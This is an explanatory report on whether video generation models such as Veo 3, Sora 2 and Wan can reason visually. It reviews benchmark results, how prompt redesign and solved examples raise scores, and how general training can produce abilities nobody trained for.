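Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that Veo 3 solves problems by working through them frame by frame. They call this "chain-of-frames", after chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. What the language model has already written can shape what it writes next. In a video of a maze, each position of the circle might similarly help determine the next one.

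The researchers proposed this but did not test it. Their comparison with Nano Banana is partly evidence against it, because that model draws only one picture and did just as well on rectangular mazes. But Nano Banana failed completely on irregular mazes and scored much lower on symmetry, which supports the proposal, although the two models differ in many other ways. The analogy with language models also fits poorly with how diffusion models work, since they denoise all the frames together, and Newman and colleagues found that Wan 2.2's route was largely fixed within the first few denoising steps.

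### Lower scores in later tests

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) responded to the Google DeepMind study a month later in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their problem set, MME-CoF (CoF stands for chain-of-frames), has 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts, medical images and clicking on the right part of a computer screen. They made six videos for each problem and averaged the scores, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues had usually reported the best of ten.

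Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Sora 2 had the highest average, at 1.72. Veo 3 scored 1.45 and an early version of Kling scored 0.64. Sora 2's lead over Veo 3 is small, and with only 59 problems, it could easily be due to which ones the researchers chose.

The averages hide large differences between the criteria. Veo 3 scored 1.89 for keeping the picture stable but only 0.54 for following the instructions. Kling had the highest score for stability, 2.43, but scored almost zero for following instructions. A model could therefore raise its average by making a steady video without attempting the problem. None of the five criteria directly measures whether the answer is right.

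Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches, though not on every attempt. On a long route with many branches, it made wrong turns and jumped from place to place. In a simple grid task, it repeatedly failed to follow the specified steps and drifted towards the centre. When asked to connect points in a geometry problem, it sometimes drew a symmetrical or familiar shape instead of the one requested.

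Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners and rely more on familiar patterns than on general principles. The first claim is well supported and doesn't contradict the Google DeepMind results, since a model that succeeds on one attempt in seven will have a low average score but a fairly high best-of-ten score. The second claim is plausible but harder to establish, because a model that had learned a rule might still fail to draw the result accurately.

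Using an AI model as the judge is another weakness. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several AI models grade the same videos twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version of the model that graded MME-CoF, changed its score in 92.8% of cases, by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI judges also missed obvious errors. For example, three judges each gave at least 0.80 to a video that showed a ball in the wrong colour.

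The models did somewhat better on *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026), a larger set of problems from the same line of research. Veo 3.1 scored 56 out of 100 for reasoning and Sora 2 scored 50, the reverse of their order in the first test.

### A comparison with people

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (February 2026), by more than 50 researchers from 32 institutions, presents a test of 100 tasks with five problems each. In one task, the model must show a key being found in a maze and taken to the door of the same colour. The pictures are simple and computer-generated, and a program scores each video by fixed rules, without an AI judge. People also compared videos from nine models, and their ranking closely matched the one from the automatic scores.

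| | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.974 |
| Sora 2 | 0.546 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.480 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | 0.403 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.371 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.369 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.273 |

The program gives partial credit, so these scores are not the share of problems solved. In the task with the key, a video gets 30% of the points if the dot moves through the maze away from its start, 35% if it collects the key, 25% if it reaches the right door and 10% if it does these in the right order. A video in which the dot wandered through the maze without finding the key could score 0.30. Even HunyuanVideo, one of the two weakest models, scored 0.273, so part of Veo 3.1's 0.480 probably comes from videos that did not solve the problem. The gap between video models and people may be larger than the table shows.

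Some failures have more to do with control than with reasoning. Asked to delete a marked symbol and leave the others alone, Sora 2 deleted the right symbol but then rearranged the rest. Veo 3 tends to make similar changes, which is why Wiedemer and colleagues reported best-frame scores. A system that scores the whole video will count such a result as a failure even if the model found the answer.

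The researchers also trained Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 examples of such tasks. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.685, higher than the score of any commercial model in the comparison. The original model's low score was therefore partly due to a lack of relevant training.

Most of the improvement came from the first 200,000 examples, after which the scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the design of current video models limits how far such training can go. Another possible explanation is that all the examples came from the same 100 tasks, and a greater variety might have helped more. Xu and colleagues later trained Wan 2.2 on 250 tasks. On a harder test, it scored 0.532 on tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.486 for the version trained on 100. This suggests that variety helps a little.

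### Progress and the newest scores

Wiedemer and colleagues have two replies to evidence of poor performance. The first is that any score is a lower limit on what a model can do, since a better prompt or picture might raise it. There is good evidence for this; *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026), for instance, reports that redrawing the picture cut Veo 3.1's error rate by more than 75% in some versions of the tasks. But the argument applies to a model's hidden abilities, not to what a user gets from an ordinary prompt.

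Their second reply is that video models are improving quickly. Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 in May 2025, and the success rate in the maze test rose from 14% with Veo 2 to 78% with Veo 3. Two versions are not enough to establish a trend, and the researchers have since softened their prediction slightly. Wiedemer and colleagues originally wrote in their summary that video models "are on a path" to becoming general models for vision. In the version for ICML, a machine learning conference held in 2026, they changed "are" to "may be".

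Two tests published in August 2026 include newer models. Xu and colleagues' test has 100 tasks, some revised from the February study and some new. The new tasks have more complicated pictures and more often require several steps. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 27 tasks with realistic pictures, because the team found that video models fail more often on abstract ones. It multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules, so a model has to do both to score well.

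| | He and colleagues (0 to 100) | Xu and colleagues (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 0.499 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | – |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 0.392 |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 0.309 |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 0.182 |

Veo 3.1 scores well below Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 in both tests. Its score fell from 0.480 in February to 0.309 because the test is now harder, and Wan 2.2's score fell by about as much.

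Kling's results suggest real progress. Kling 2.6 scored well below Veo 3.1 in the February study, but Kling 3.0 scored well above it in Xu and colleagues' test. Some of this progress could come from deliberate training, since the February study released a million training examples that any developer could have used since then. ByteDance is less likely to have used them for Seedance 2.0, which came out the same month.

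Neither test measures how well video models do on visual problems in general. He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model solved one of its trial problems and at least one model failed, so their scores were bound to fall somewhere in the middle. An AI model also graded the videos. MiniMax-H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored high, which is useful because it is an open-weight model that investigators can easily test without a prompt rewriter. On rule-based puzzles, it did better than every commercial model in the test, including Seedance 2.0.

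Xu and colleagues also tested still-image models on versions of the same problems that could be answered with one or more pictures. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.564 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 0.557, both higher than Seedance 2.0. These results count against the view that video models have an advantage in visual reasoning because they can show each step. Seedance 2.0 did have an advantage on tasks that involved moving or rotating something, where it scored 0.588 on one half of the test, compared with 0.243 for Nano Banana Pro.

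Google's newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, is not in either test. *Sci-VBench* (2026), which tests videos about science and other specialist subjects, gives it an average of 3.38, the highest of 16 models. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 scored about 3.0. Human judges also ranked Gemini Omni Flash first. However, its lead on science questions may come from the Gemini part of the model rather than from training on video.

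## Better prompts raise the scores of unchanged models

Wiedemer and colleagues had argued that a better prompt might raise a model's score, and in 2026 Google DeepMind published two studies that measured by how much. Both studies used models already on the market and changed only the prompts.

*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (July) reports that Veo 3.1 and other models solve more puzzles when an image editor first redraws the puzzle as a realistic photo. Six of its ten authors also worked on the 2025 Veo 3 study. *Video models are in-context learners* (November) reports that two newer models make fewer errors when the prompt includes solved examples.

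### Redrawing a puzzle

The July study's main test uses 100 simple line drawings. Each shows a white circle for a ball, several sloping black lines for ramps, and three buckets at the bottom. The video model receives the drawing as its first frame and has to show the ball rolling down. The bucket where the ball lands counts as the model's answer, so random guessing would be right about one time in three.

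Visual prompt engineering adds three steps before the video model starts work:

1. A person or a language model describes a new look for the picture.
2. An image editor redraws the picture several times to fit the description.
3. A filter, usually an AI model that can interpret images, compares the new versions with the original and keeps the best one.

The video model then receives the chosen picture in place of the original.

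For the ball-and-ramp puzzle, the researchers wrote the description themselves, telling Nano Banana Pro to turn the circle into a small red billiard ball and each line into a wooden shelf of the same length, slope and position. Nano Banana Pro made five versions of each picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the best. The researchers then checked the pictures to make sure redrawing had not made any puzzle easier.

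Each model made ten videos of every puzzle. The last two columns of the table estimate how often it solved the puzzle without guessing.

| | Drawing | Photo | Drawing, without guesses | Photo, without guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 41.3% | 59.3% | 12% | 39% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 56.3% | 67.5% | 34% | 51% |

The estimates assume that a model solves a share $s$ of the puzzles and guesses the rest, so its score is $s + \frac{1-s}{3}$. On that assumption, redrawing roughly tripled the share of puzzles that Veo 3.1 solved without guessing.

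Wan 2.2 scored close to chance on the drawings and modestly above chance on the photos. The 5-billion-parameter version reached 42.3% with an English text prompt and 43.3% with a Chinese one.

### Other things that changed

Besides replacing the drawings with photos, the researchers rewrote the text prompt, adding that the ball always moves down and never up, and that everything else stays still. They also changed the program that scored the videos. The program for the drawings looked for sudden changes near each bucket. The one for the photos followed the red ball and, if the ball ended up outside the buckets, counted the nearest bucket as the answer, so a failed video could be marked correct by luck.

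As a control, the researchers made a third set of pictures that had depth, like the photos, but unnatural surface textures. They used the same text prompt as for the photos, yet most models did not score significantly better on these pictures than on the drawings. So neither the new wording nor the impression of depth is likely to have produced the improvement on the photos, and realism is the best remaining explanation.

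A prompt rewriter could also have worked out where the ball would land. This is plausible because Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 96% of these puzzles correctly when it only has to name the bucket. The researchers therefore removed the buckets from the photos before giving them to the video models, so that a rewriter could not simply add which bucket the ball lands in. A rewriter could still have described the ball's path, so removing the buckets helps but does not rule this out.

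Wan 2.2 provides better evidence because its rewriter can be switched off. The researchers reported its scores with the rewriter off. When they turned it on for the photos, the smaller version's score fell to 37.7%. The rewriter supplied nearly all of Wan's correct answers on school exams, but it seems to have hurt performance on the photos. At least for Wan, the improvement came from the video network.

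Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because its score dropped to 4% when the researchers turned the buckets upside down so that no ball could fall into one. The model usually still named the bucket that would have been right before, although it could tell that the buckets were upside down when asked directly.

### Why photos help

Objects in abstract scenes often appeared, vanished or changed shape partway through a video. These changes prevent a model from solving a puzzle even if it can apply the rules correctly.

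One test used a scene in which a red and a blue object move along two paths until they meet. In the plainest version, the objects were circles and the paths were dashed lines. In the most realistic one, they were rail wagons on tracks. Veo 3.1 made 100 videos of each version, and people judged whether everything in the scene stayed the same throughout. None of the videos with circles passed, compared with 59% of those with wagons. There were two versions in between, and the score rose with each step towards realism.

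The researchers suggest that video models are trained mostly on realistic footage, so drawings are unfamiliar input. Alternatively, they suggest, a plain drawing may resemble a cartoon, where it's normal for things to appear and vanish suddenly.

Image generators did not show the same pattern. Nano Banana Pro, asked to draw the ball in its final position, scored 45% with the drawings and 50% with the photos. The cheaper Nano Banana 2 scored 37% with the drawings and 21% with the photos. The researchers think image generators may have learned from a wider range of styles.

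Realism can't fully explain why some prompts work better for video models either. One change that helped with mazes was a faint pixel texture that made the maze look like a recording of an arcade game. The result is hardly photorealistic, but the web has plenty of video game footage, so familiarity may matter more than realism.

### Twenty videos or one photo

Taking the most common answer from many videos can also raise an unchanged model's score, as it did for Sora 2 on the arc puzzle. The researchers compared the two methods on the ball-and-ramp puzzle.

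| Veo 3.1 | Score | Approximate cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One video from the drawing | 41.3% | $3.20 |
| Vote over 20 videos from the drawing | 50.0% | $64.00 |
| One video from the photo | 59.3% | $3.60 |
| Vote over 20 videos from the photo | 68.0% | $64.40 |

An eight-second Veo 3.1 video cost $3.20 at the time. Redrawing a picture with Nano Banana 2, which the researchers used in their later tests, cost about $0.40, including five attempts and the filter. One video from a photo scored higher than 20 from a drawing and cost about an eighteenth as much. Voting raised scores about as much for photos as for drawings, so the two methods seem to fix different problems.

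The price advantage depends on the model. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 per second, according to kv.by's *Google DeepMind выпустила ИИ-модель Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, so an eight-second video costs $0.56. Redrawing the picture would add about 70% to that cost instead of an eighth. It would still be worth doing if it raised the score as much as it did for the older Omni Flash, because a second video of the same drawing costs more than redrawing and leaves only two answers to vote between.

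### The best of 20 pictures

The largest improvements in the study come from a test in which AI models did all of the redesigning. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed 20 new looks for each of six tasks, without being given the results of earlier ones, and Nano Banana 2 redrew the pictures. The tasks included mazes, the ball-and-ramp puzzle, and a puzzle in which cars have to slide out of the way to let a red car out of a car park. One successful design turned the car park into a metal puzzle box.

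The cuts of more than 75% in Veo 3.1's error rate come from the best design for a task, which the researchers chose after seeing the scores. A user with a new puzzle could not do this. Choosing the highest of 20 scores also means that some of the improvement is luck, because the top score has usually benefited from chance.

The ball-and-ramp puzzle shows how large this effect can be. In this test, the best of the 20 new designs raised Veo 3.1's score from 57% to 73%. (The starting score was higher than 41.3% presumably because the researchers used only the first ten puzzles and had an AI model judge the videos.) Each design's score came from 100 videos. If none of the designs had made any difference, the highest score out of 20 would still have been about

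$$0.57 + 1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{100}} \approx 0.66$$

or 66%, where 1.87 is the number of standard errors by which the highest of 20 random results exceeds the average. A score of 73% is high enough that the design probably did help, but by less than 16 points. Most of the other designs did not help much on this task.

Some tests were even smaller, with only five pictures for sorting numbers and five for finding objects of a certain colour and shape. A second method of redesign, which changed one detail at a time and used the scores to decide what to try next, eliminated every error in the sorting task. That result counts the best version found for each picture separately.

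The researchers state that these results are for the best design, and for several tasks they also report the average. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed both the picture and the text prompt for the sorting task. The original scored about 4%, while the best of 20 combinations scored 82% and the average was 24.5%. The average is a better estimate of what a single new design would score. Most of the 82% came from picking the best combination, but the changes also helped on average, raising the score to about six times the original.

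Their main ball-and-ramp result avoids the problem, because they used one description for all 100 puzzles. The researchers also tested a method that a user could follow, which is to make several designs, generate a video from each, and take the most common answer. For a given budget, this usually worked better than making more videos from fewer designs. The method works only when the answers can be put to a vote. For mazes and the car puzzle, where the answer is a whole route or series of moves, the researchers instead reported how often the videos succeeded. A user would need some other way to pick a good one.

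### When redrawing gives the answer away

A new picture could also raise the score by making the task easier. The researchers told the image editor to preserve the layout and the number of objects, and the filter rejected versions that departed from the original. They found the 20 designs for each task faithful to the original. These checks are a reasonable safeguard for a change such as turning lines into shelves, which does not reveal where the ball will land.

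One method changed the input picture one detail at a time. The researchers consider the changes below compatible with the original challenge, but whoever makes them has already solved part of it. In one task, Veo 3.1 had to make the two blue circles glow in a picture that also contained red circles and blue squares. It did better when the two blue circles were enlarged, when the other shapes were faded, and when only the blue circles looked solid. Each of these changes points out the right objects, which was the whole task. In another task, Veo 3.1 had to connect circles of the same colour, and one recommended change was to add faint dotted lines between the matching pairs.

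He and colleagues did this deliberately for seven tasks by adding a full step-by-step solution to the text prompt. They wanted to find the highest score a model can reach when it only has to carry out a solution. That score is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the model can solve the task on its own.

Other changes helped without revealing any of the solution. Thick outlines and dark backgrounds made the coloured circles easier to connect, while graph paper behind them led to failure in all 18 videos. No change worked on every task. Dark backgrounds also helped with sorting numbers, but were unreliable when Veo 3.1 had to find the blue circles.

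### Changing the words instead

The Google DeepMind researchers also kept the same pictures and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 new text prompts for each of four tasks. In the sorting task, the best new text raised Veo 3.1's score from 4% to 86%, while the best new picture raised it to 76%. On average, though, new pictures helped more than new text in both the sorting task and the search for blue circles. Neither helped much with connecting the circles. Changing the text and picture together generally helped less than changing only the picture.

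A 96% failure rate on the sorting task is surprising for a model that can sort three numbers. The original prompt asked for the numbers to pop and disappear in order, starting with the smallest. The new prompts kept the order but changed what the numbers should do, such as turn green or fall off the bottom of the screen.

Some of these ways of showing the answer are probably easier to animate than popping, especially for a model that tends to keep things as they were in the first frame. Veo 3.1's low score on the original prompt was therefore poor evidence about whether it could put numbers in order. Failures on other tasks may also be poor evidence of what video models can do, since most tests use only one way of showing the answer.

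An AI judge scored these videos. It agreed with a human rater on 188 of 216 videos from the three tasks other than the ball-and-ramp puzzle, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Lenient marking is therefore unlikely to explain the jump from 4% to 86%.

### Adding solved examples

A new picture or text prompt still gives the model only an instruction. The November study added solved examples to test in-context learning. Some tasks are hard to specify without examples. A user who wants a picture of a person's joints as a stick figure, with a particular colour for each limb, will find it easier to show one than to describe it.

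The study covers Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. 网易's *Google DeepMind新研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes the experiments in detail. For the main one, the researchers invented a task so that the models were unlikely to have been trained on it. A computer stores each point of a picture as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The task is to change these numbers by a fixed rule, which can swap them, shift them round or invert them. For instance, a rule that swaps red with blue and inverts green turns an orange-red point (200, 50, 30) turquoise (30, 205, 200).

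The prompt always described the rule in the same words. The only difference was whether it also included pictures or videos showing the rule applied. The researchers measured the average squared difference between the model's output and the correct result, and divided it by the same measure for the unchanged input:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\text{output}, \text{target})}{\text{MSE}(\text{input}, \text{target})}$$

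A model that returned the picture untouched would therefore have an error of 100%, and a perfect answer would have an error of zero.

The researchers tried 32 ways of showing a video model an example, covering every workable combination of a few choices. They could upload each example as a separate file, arrange the examples in a grid, or play them one after another in a single clip. They could show only the finished result or include the original. They could ask the model to edit a file, fill in a missing part, extend a clip or generate a new one.

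Without examples, Omni 1.1 did worse than leaving the picture alone in almost every format. One example reduced its error in 31 of the 32 formats. Going from one example to four reduced it further in 28 formats for pictures and 20 for videos. The picture result is very unlikely to be luck, but the video result is weaker evidence, because even if the extra examples made no difference, at least 20 of 32 formats would improve by chance about 11% of the time.

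Each doubling of the number of examples cut the error by roughly the same proportion. This power law explained 86% of the variation.

The two models also did better with examples on most of eight other tasks. Four were standard vision tasks, such as estimating how far away each part of a scene is, and the others included mazes and simulated physics. This evidence is less systematic, because 网易 reports that on most tasks some arrangement of examples beat the instruction alone. The arrangement that worked may have differed from task to task, so a user would have to find it first, as with the best of 20 pictures.

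The researchers then combined examples with repeated attempts. Adding examples and choosing the best of several videos each lowered the error, and doing both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate improvements. This is likely because a model that applies the wrong rule will keep missing in the same way however many attempts it gets, while one that applies roughly the right rule will sometimes come very close. The researchers present the best-of-several results as an upper limit because they chose the best video by comparing each one with the correct answer, and nobody could choose better without that answer.

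### What the models learned from the examples

The study counts as in-context learning any adaptation to the examples that lowers the error. Omni 1.1 might have inferred the colour rule, or only used more turquoise because the finished pictures contained a lot of it. Copying an example's general colours could reduce the error considerably, especially for a model whose results had been worse than doing nothing.

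Including examples with similar colours but a different rule could show whether the model is imitating the colours or using the relation between each original and its result. The error would fall just as much if it were imitating the colours, and rise if it were using the relation.

It is also unclear which part of each product learns from the examples. Google built Omni partly on a language model, and language models are good at learning from examples. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google promotes the model's use of Gemini's world knowledge and its reasoning about what should happen next. A prompt rewriter that only turned the examples into a written rule would have added little in the colour task, because the prompt already described the rule. A language model connected more closely to the generator, as in UniVideo, could have helped more. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 is some evidence that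 the ability doesn't depend on Gemini, but that product may include a language model too.

According to kv.by, Google promotes reference pictures and clips mainly as a way to keep faces, products and styles consistent. Learning a rule from pairs of pictures is a different use. But developers usually train editing models on before-and-after pictures, so the examples in the colour task may not have been very different from Omni's training data. The ability is better described as untested before November than as clearly unplanned.

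Google DeepMind presents this as the first evidence that unmodified video generators can learn in context, which is true only in a narrow sense. *Video Diffusion Transformers are In-Context Learners* (2024) had already reported the ability in models tuned for it, and *Video In-Context Learning* describes transformers that imitated a demonstration video in a new setting after training only on ordinary video. An unmodified Sora 2 had also done slightly better on coloured-grid puzzles with several examples than with one. The new study is much more thorough than the Sora 2 test, and because its task was invented, memorised answers are a less likely explanation.

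*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (April 2026), published before the release of Omni and Seedance 2.5, reported a less favourable result. In one of its tests, a model had to respond to a user's feedback over several turns and infer from the context what the user wanted. The best video models succeeded less than 10% of the time on the first turn and never on the second. Success rates remained modest even when a language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, interpreted the context and rewrote the instruction for them.

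The two studies would be compatible even if they had used the same models. Any reduction in error improves the score on the colour task, while a video passes the April test only if it is correct. A model can therefore learn a good deal from its examples and still fail the April test.

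## How general training produces abilities nobody asked for

Veo 3 can sometimes separate objects from their backgrounds and solve mazes, though Google DeepMind's researchers say nobody trained it to do either. There are three main explanations for such abilities. The training videos may already contain the task in some form. The network may also be reusing what it had to learn about shapes, objects and motion to predict realistic video. Or it may be combining skills that it learned separately. All three could be true of the same ability. Abilities can also come from a prompt rewriter, as Sora 2's exam answers probably did.

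### Tasks already in the training videos

Videos on the web include drawing lessons, before-and-after shots of renovated rooms and footage from film sets. Training a network to predict such clips also trains it to add things to a picture or replace its background, although nobody chose the clips for that reason.

Veo 3's segmentation scores, 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one, suggest that the content of its training videos matters. Wiedemer and colleagues think green screens may explain the difference. To predict green-screen footage, the network has to reproduce the sharp boundary between a person and flat green.

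The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of green screens, though, because white may be a harder background to tell objects apart from, since many have white or very pale parts. A better test would add blue, which film-makers also use for screens, and two equally strong colours that they don't use, such as orange and purple. If green screens are the cause, green and blue should both do better than orange and purple. The score of 0.66 with white is fairly high, so most of the ability doesn't depend on asking for green.

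Veo 3.1 also solved more puzzles when they looked like photos, and it did better on mazes with a texture resembling an arcade game.

A network may need very few examples of a task. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that varied in colour and size, controlling the number of pictures of each kind. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for a model to start changing colours in combinations it had never seen. Changing shapes required more pictures, and below a certain number the model did not learn to do it. These numbers don't apply to a model like Veo 3, but they make it plausible that a developer could overlook the clips that taught a particular skill.

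This explanation is almost impossible to refute without the training data, because the web has so much video that somebody can find a likely source for nearly any ability. For example, Veo 3's score on white backgrounds could come from product photography. The explanation works best for recall of something specific, such as the voice that Seedance 2.0 gave Pan Tianhong. It works less well for the random patterns that Veo 3 mirrored more reliably than familiar shapes. Clips with mirror effects could have taught the model how to mirror an image, but they probably didn't include those patterns.

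### Knowledge that other tasks can reuse

Suppose a training clip shows a dog walking behind a tree, and noise hides most of the picture. To predict the clean clip well, the network needs information about where the dog ends and the background begins, which of the two is closer, and where the dog will reappear. Outlining the dog or estimating its distance from the camera requires much of the same information.

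One test of this is to give a video generator a little extra training on such a task and see how quickly it learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this with Alibaba's Wan 2.1 in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026). Their system, GenCeption, can estimate depth, separate people from backgrounds, track the camera's position or locate the joints of the body, depending on the text prompt.

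Besides changing the network's weights, the team changed how it runs. GenCeption receives a clean video instead of noise and produces its answer in one pass instead of about 50. For most tasks, the answer is another video, such as one in which brightness represents distance. This format keeps the output close to what Wan already generates.

The training set had 7,500 computer-generated videos of people, made from 800 digital figures and 200 recorded movements. The team then compared Wan with VideoMAE V2, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of a clip, and V-JEPA, which had learned to predict an internal description of those parts. The table shows the average error in estimated distance across three tests, as a percentage of the true distance.

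| Starting network | Parameters | Videos used to train for depth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 7,500 | 28.1% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 7,500 | 15.4% |
| Wan 2.1, small | 1.3 billion | 7,500 | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | 7,500 | 9.3% |
| Wan 2.1, large | 14 billion | about 8,080 | 7.1% |
| D4RT (specialised) | 1 billion | about 1 million | 8.2% |
| VGGT-Ω (specialised) | 1 billion | about 3 million | 6.7% |

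Trained on about 8,080 videos, the large version did better than one leading specialised model and nearly as well as another. That count leaves out the enormous collection of videos and images that Alibaba had already used to train Wan, and the experiment suggests that this earlier training was essential. When the team started from random weights instead of Wan's, the network barely improved during training. The more of Wan's layers they kept, the better it did.

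The comparison between Wan and the other two networks is less clear. The GenCeption team see it as suggestive evidence that learning to generate video teaches a network more than the other methods do. But the three networks also learned from different videos, and even the small version of Wan is somewhat larger than VideoMAE V2. A fair comparison would train networks of the same size on the same videos.

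GenCeption also worked on subjects that were missing from its extra training. The synthetic videos for depth and outlines showed one person at a time, but in the team's examples it also handles groups of people, animals and robots. In one, it picks out a cat's whiskers, a finer detail than anything in its training examples. That knowledge very likely came from Wan's original training. However, the evidence for animals and robots consists of selected pictures rather than success rates.

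Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *From Generation to Generalization*, used far fewer examples. They took pairs of pictures, such as a photo of a dog and a black-and-white mask of its outline, and turned each pair into a short video that changes from one picture into the other. They then trained a LoRA, the kind of small add-on that hobbyists make for Wan, without changing the model's own weights. The neutral text prompt didn't describe the task. Given a new photo, the model generated a video whose last frame counted as the answer.

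Two open-weight models produced the results below. The segmentation score measures how well the generated outline of a dog overlaps with the correct one. The pose score is the share of heads, torsos, arms and legs that the model put in roughly the right place, and extra ones don't lower the score. Both scores are out of 100.

| Examples | Segmentation, CogVideoX1.5 | Segmentation, LTX-Video | Pose, CogVideoX1.5 | Pose, LTX-Video |
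|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 46.4 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 51.3 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 48.5 | 35.4 | 59.3 | 26.4 |
| 30 | 58.2 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 38.5 |

These scores are poor compared with those of specialised models, but thirty pictures are very few for learning what a dog's outline looks like in any photo. Simpler tasks, such as copying an artistic style, needed only one example.

Acuaviva and colleagues compare CogVideoX1.5, which has 5 billion parameters, with LTX-Video, which has 2 billion, and conclude that larger models learn better from a few examples. That would make the ability emergent in something like the narrow sense. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the two models come from different developers and also differ in design and training data.

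The same method solved 16.75% of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI, a coloured-grid test. Sora 2 failed almost completely on the test's harder successor. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, solved 9% of the first version. The comparison favours the video model, which had extra training on each task's examples, while GPT-4o only received them in its prompt. Even so, the video model solved tasks that are very different from ordinary video.

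### Why a prompt may not be enough

These experiments support the idea of reusable knowledge, but they don't show that a user could get a depth map out of Wan by asking for one. A network might contain the information needed to outline a dog and still have no connection between the words "draw its outline" and that information. Fine-tuning can build that connection, but someone typing into a web page can't change the weights, or feed in a clean video and stop after one pass as GenCeption does. Neither set of scores above includes the unmodified model working from a written instruction, which would show how much of the result was available without modifying the model.

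Acuaviva and colleagues argue that a model could not learn a task from so few examples unless it already had the relevant knowledge. An experiment by Okawa and colleagues fits this argument. They chose training pictures that led a small model to draw small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on more pictures either failed to correct the mistake or made the model lose abilities it already had. So, at least in a small model, a little extra training does not always add the ability the trainer wants.

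Veo 3, which outlined objects and traced edges from a written instruction, is still the best evidence that a prompt alone can elicit such knowledge. But the fine-tuning studies used other models, and nobody outside Google can examine Veo 3's internals.

### Combining skills learned separately

A model trained to edit images and generate videos might also be able to edit videos, even with few training examples of video editing. *EditVerse* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model developed largely at Adobe Research. Its training set had 6 million examples of image editing but only 288,000 of video editing. The video examples covered tasks such as adding, removing or replacing objects and changing the style. The trained model could also change the weather in a video or turn a turtle into crystal, though neither task was covered by the video examples.

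To find the source of this ability, the researchers retrained the model without parts of its training data. An AI judge scored the edited videos.

| Image data | Video generation data | Video editing data | Editing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 3.62 |
| No | No | Yes | 5.76 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 6.40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6.52 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.95 |

Training on examples of other tasks clearly helped. Adding image data to the video edits raised the score by 0.76, and adding ordinary video generation raised it by 0.64. Adding both raised it by 1.19, slightly less than the sum, so there is no sign that the two kinds of data together provided a benefit that neither could alone.

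The first row is the closest to an unplanned ability. Without any examples of video editing, the model could still make some edits, but it scored 3.62, lower than the 4.41 and 5.26 of older methods that need no training for editing. Combination seems to have mostly extended a skill the model had already practised, rather than created a new one. The scores are averages over 20 kinds of edit. Separate scores for the edits missing from the video examples, such as changing the weather, would have tested the idea more directly.

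Small models make the process easier to follow because researchers can choose exactly what to train them on. In their main experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on pictures of large red circles and on pictures that differed from these only in size, only in color, or only in shape. The training data contained no small blue triangles, which differ in all three. The model first learned to produce the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from a training combination in one property, and finally, rather suddenly, the small blue triangle.

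Their explanation is that a combined task needs every one of its parts. Suppose a task requires $n$ skills, and in each step of training the model has a chance $p$ of acquiring any given one. If the skills are independent, the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If a model has a 50% chance of having learned each of four skills, the chance $P$ that it has learned all four is only 6%. When the chance for each skill reaches 90%, $P$ is 66%. An ability that needs all four can therefore seem to appear suddenly, even though each skill improves gradually.

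The same multiplication could explain part of Veo's progress on mazes. A correct video has to keep the circle intact, keep it off the walls, choose the right route and stop at the goal. If these four skills succeeded independently and equally often, Veo 2's estimated success rate of 1.5% per attempt would mean that each worked about 35% of the time, and Veo 3's 14% would mean about 61%. The model would be about nine times as likely to solve the maze, even though each skill's success rate had less than doubled. The real skills are neither independent nor equally hard, but the example shows that a big jump in a score doesn't require a new ability.

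Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models. They compare their small models to the mice and flies that biologists study before turning to people. When they repeated the experiment with photos of celebrities, the pattern held only partly.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model can learn to combine concepts before a normal prompt can bring out that skill. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, using a prompt made of numbers for colour and size. In some of the five runs, the model drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, but in others it never did.

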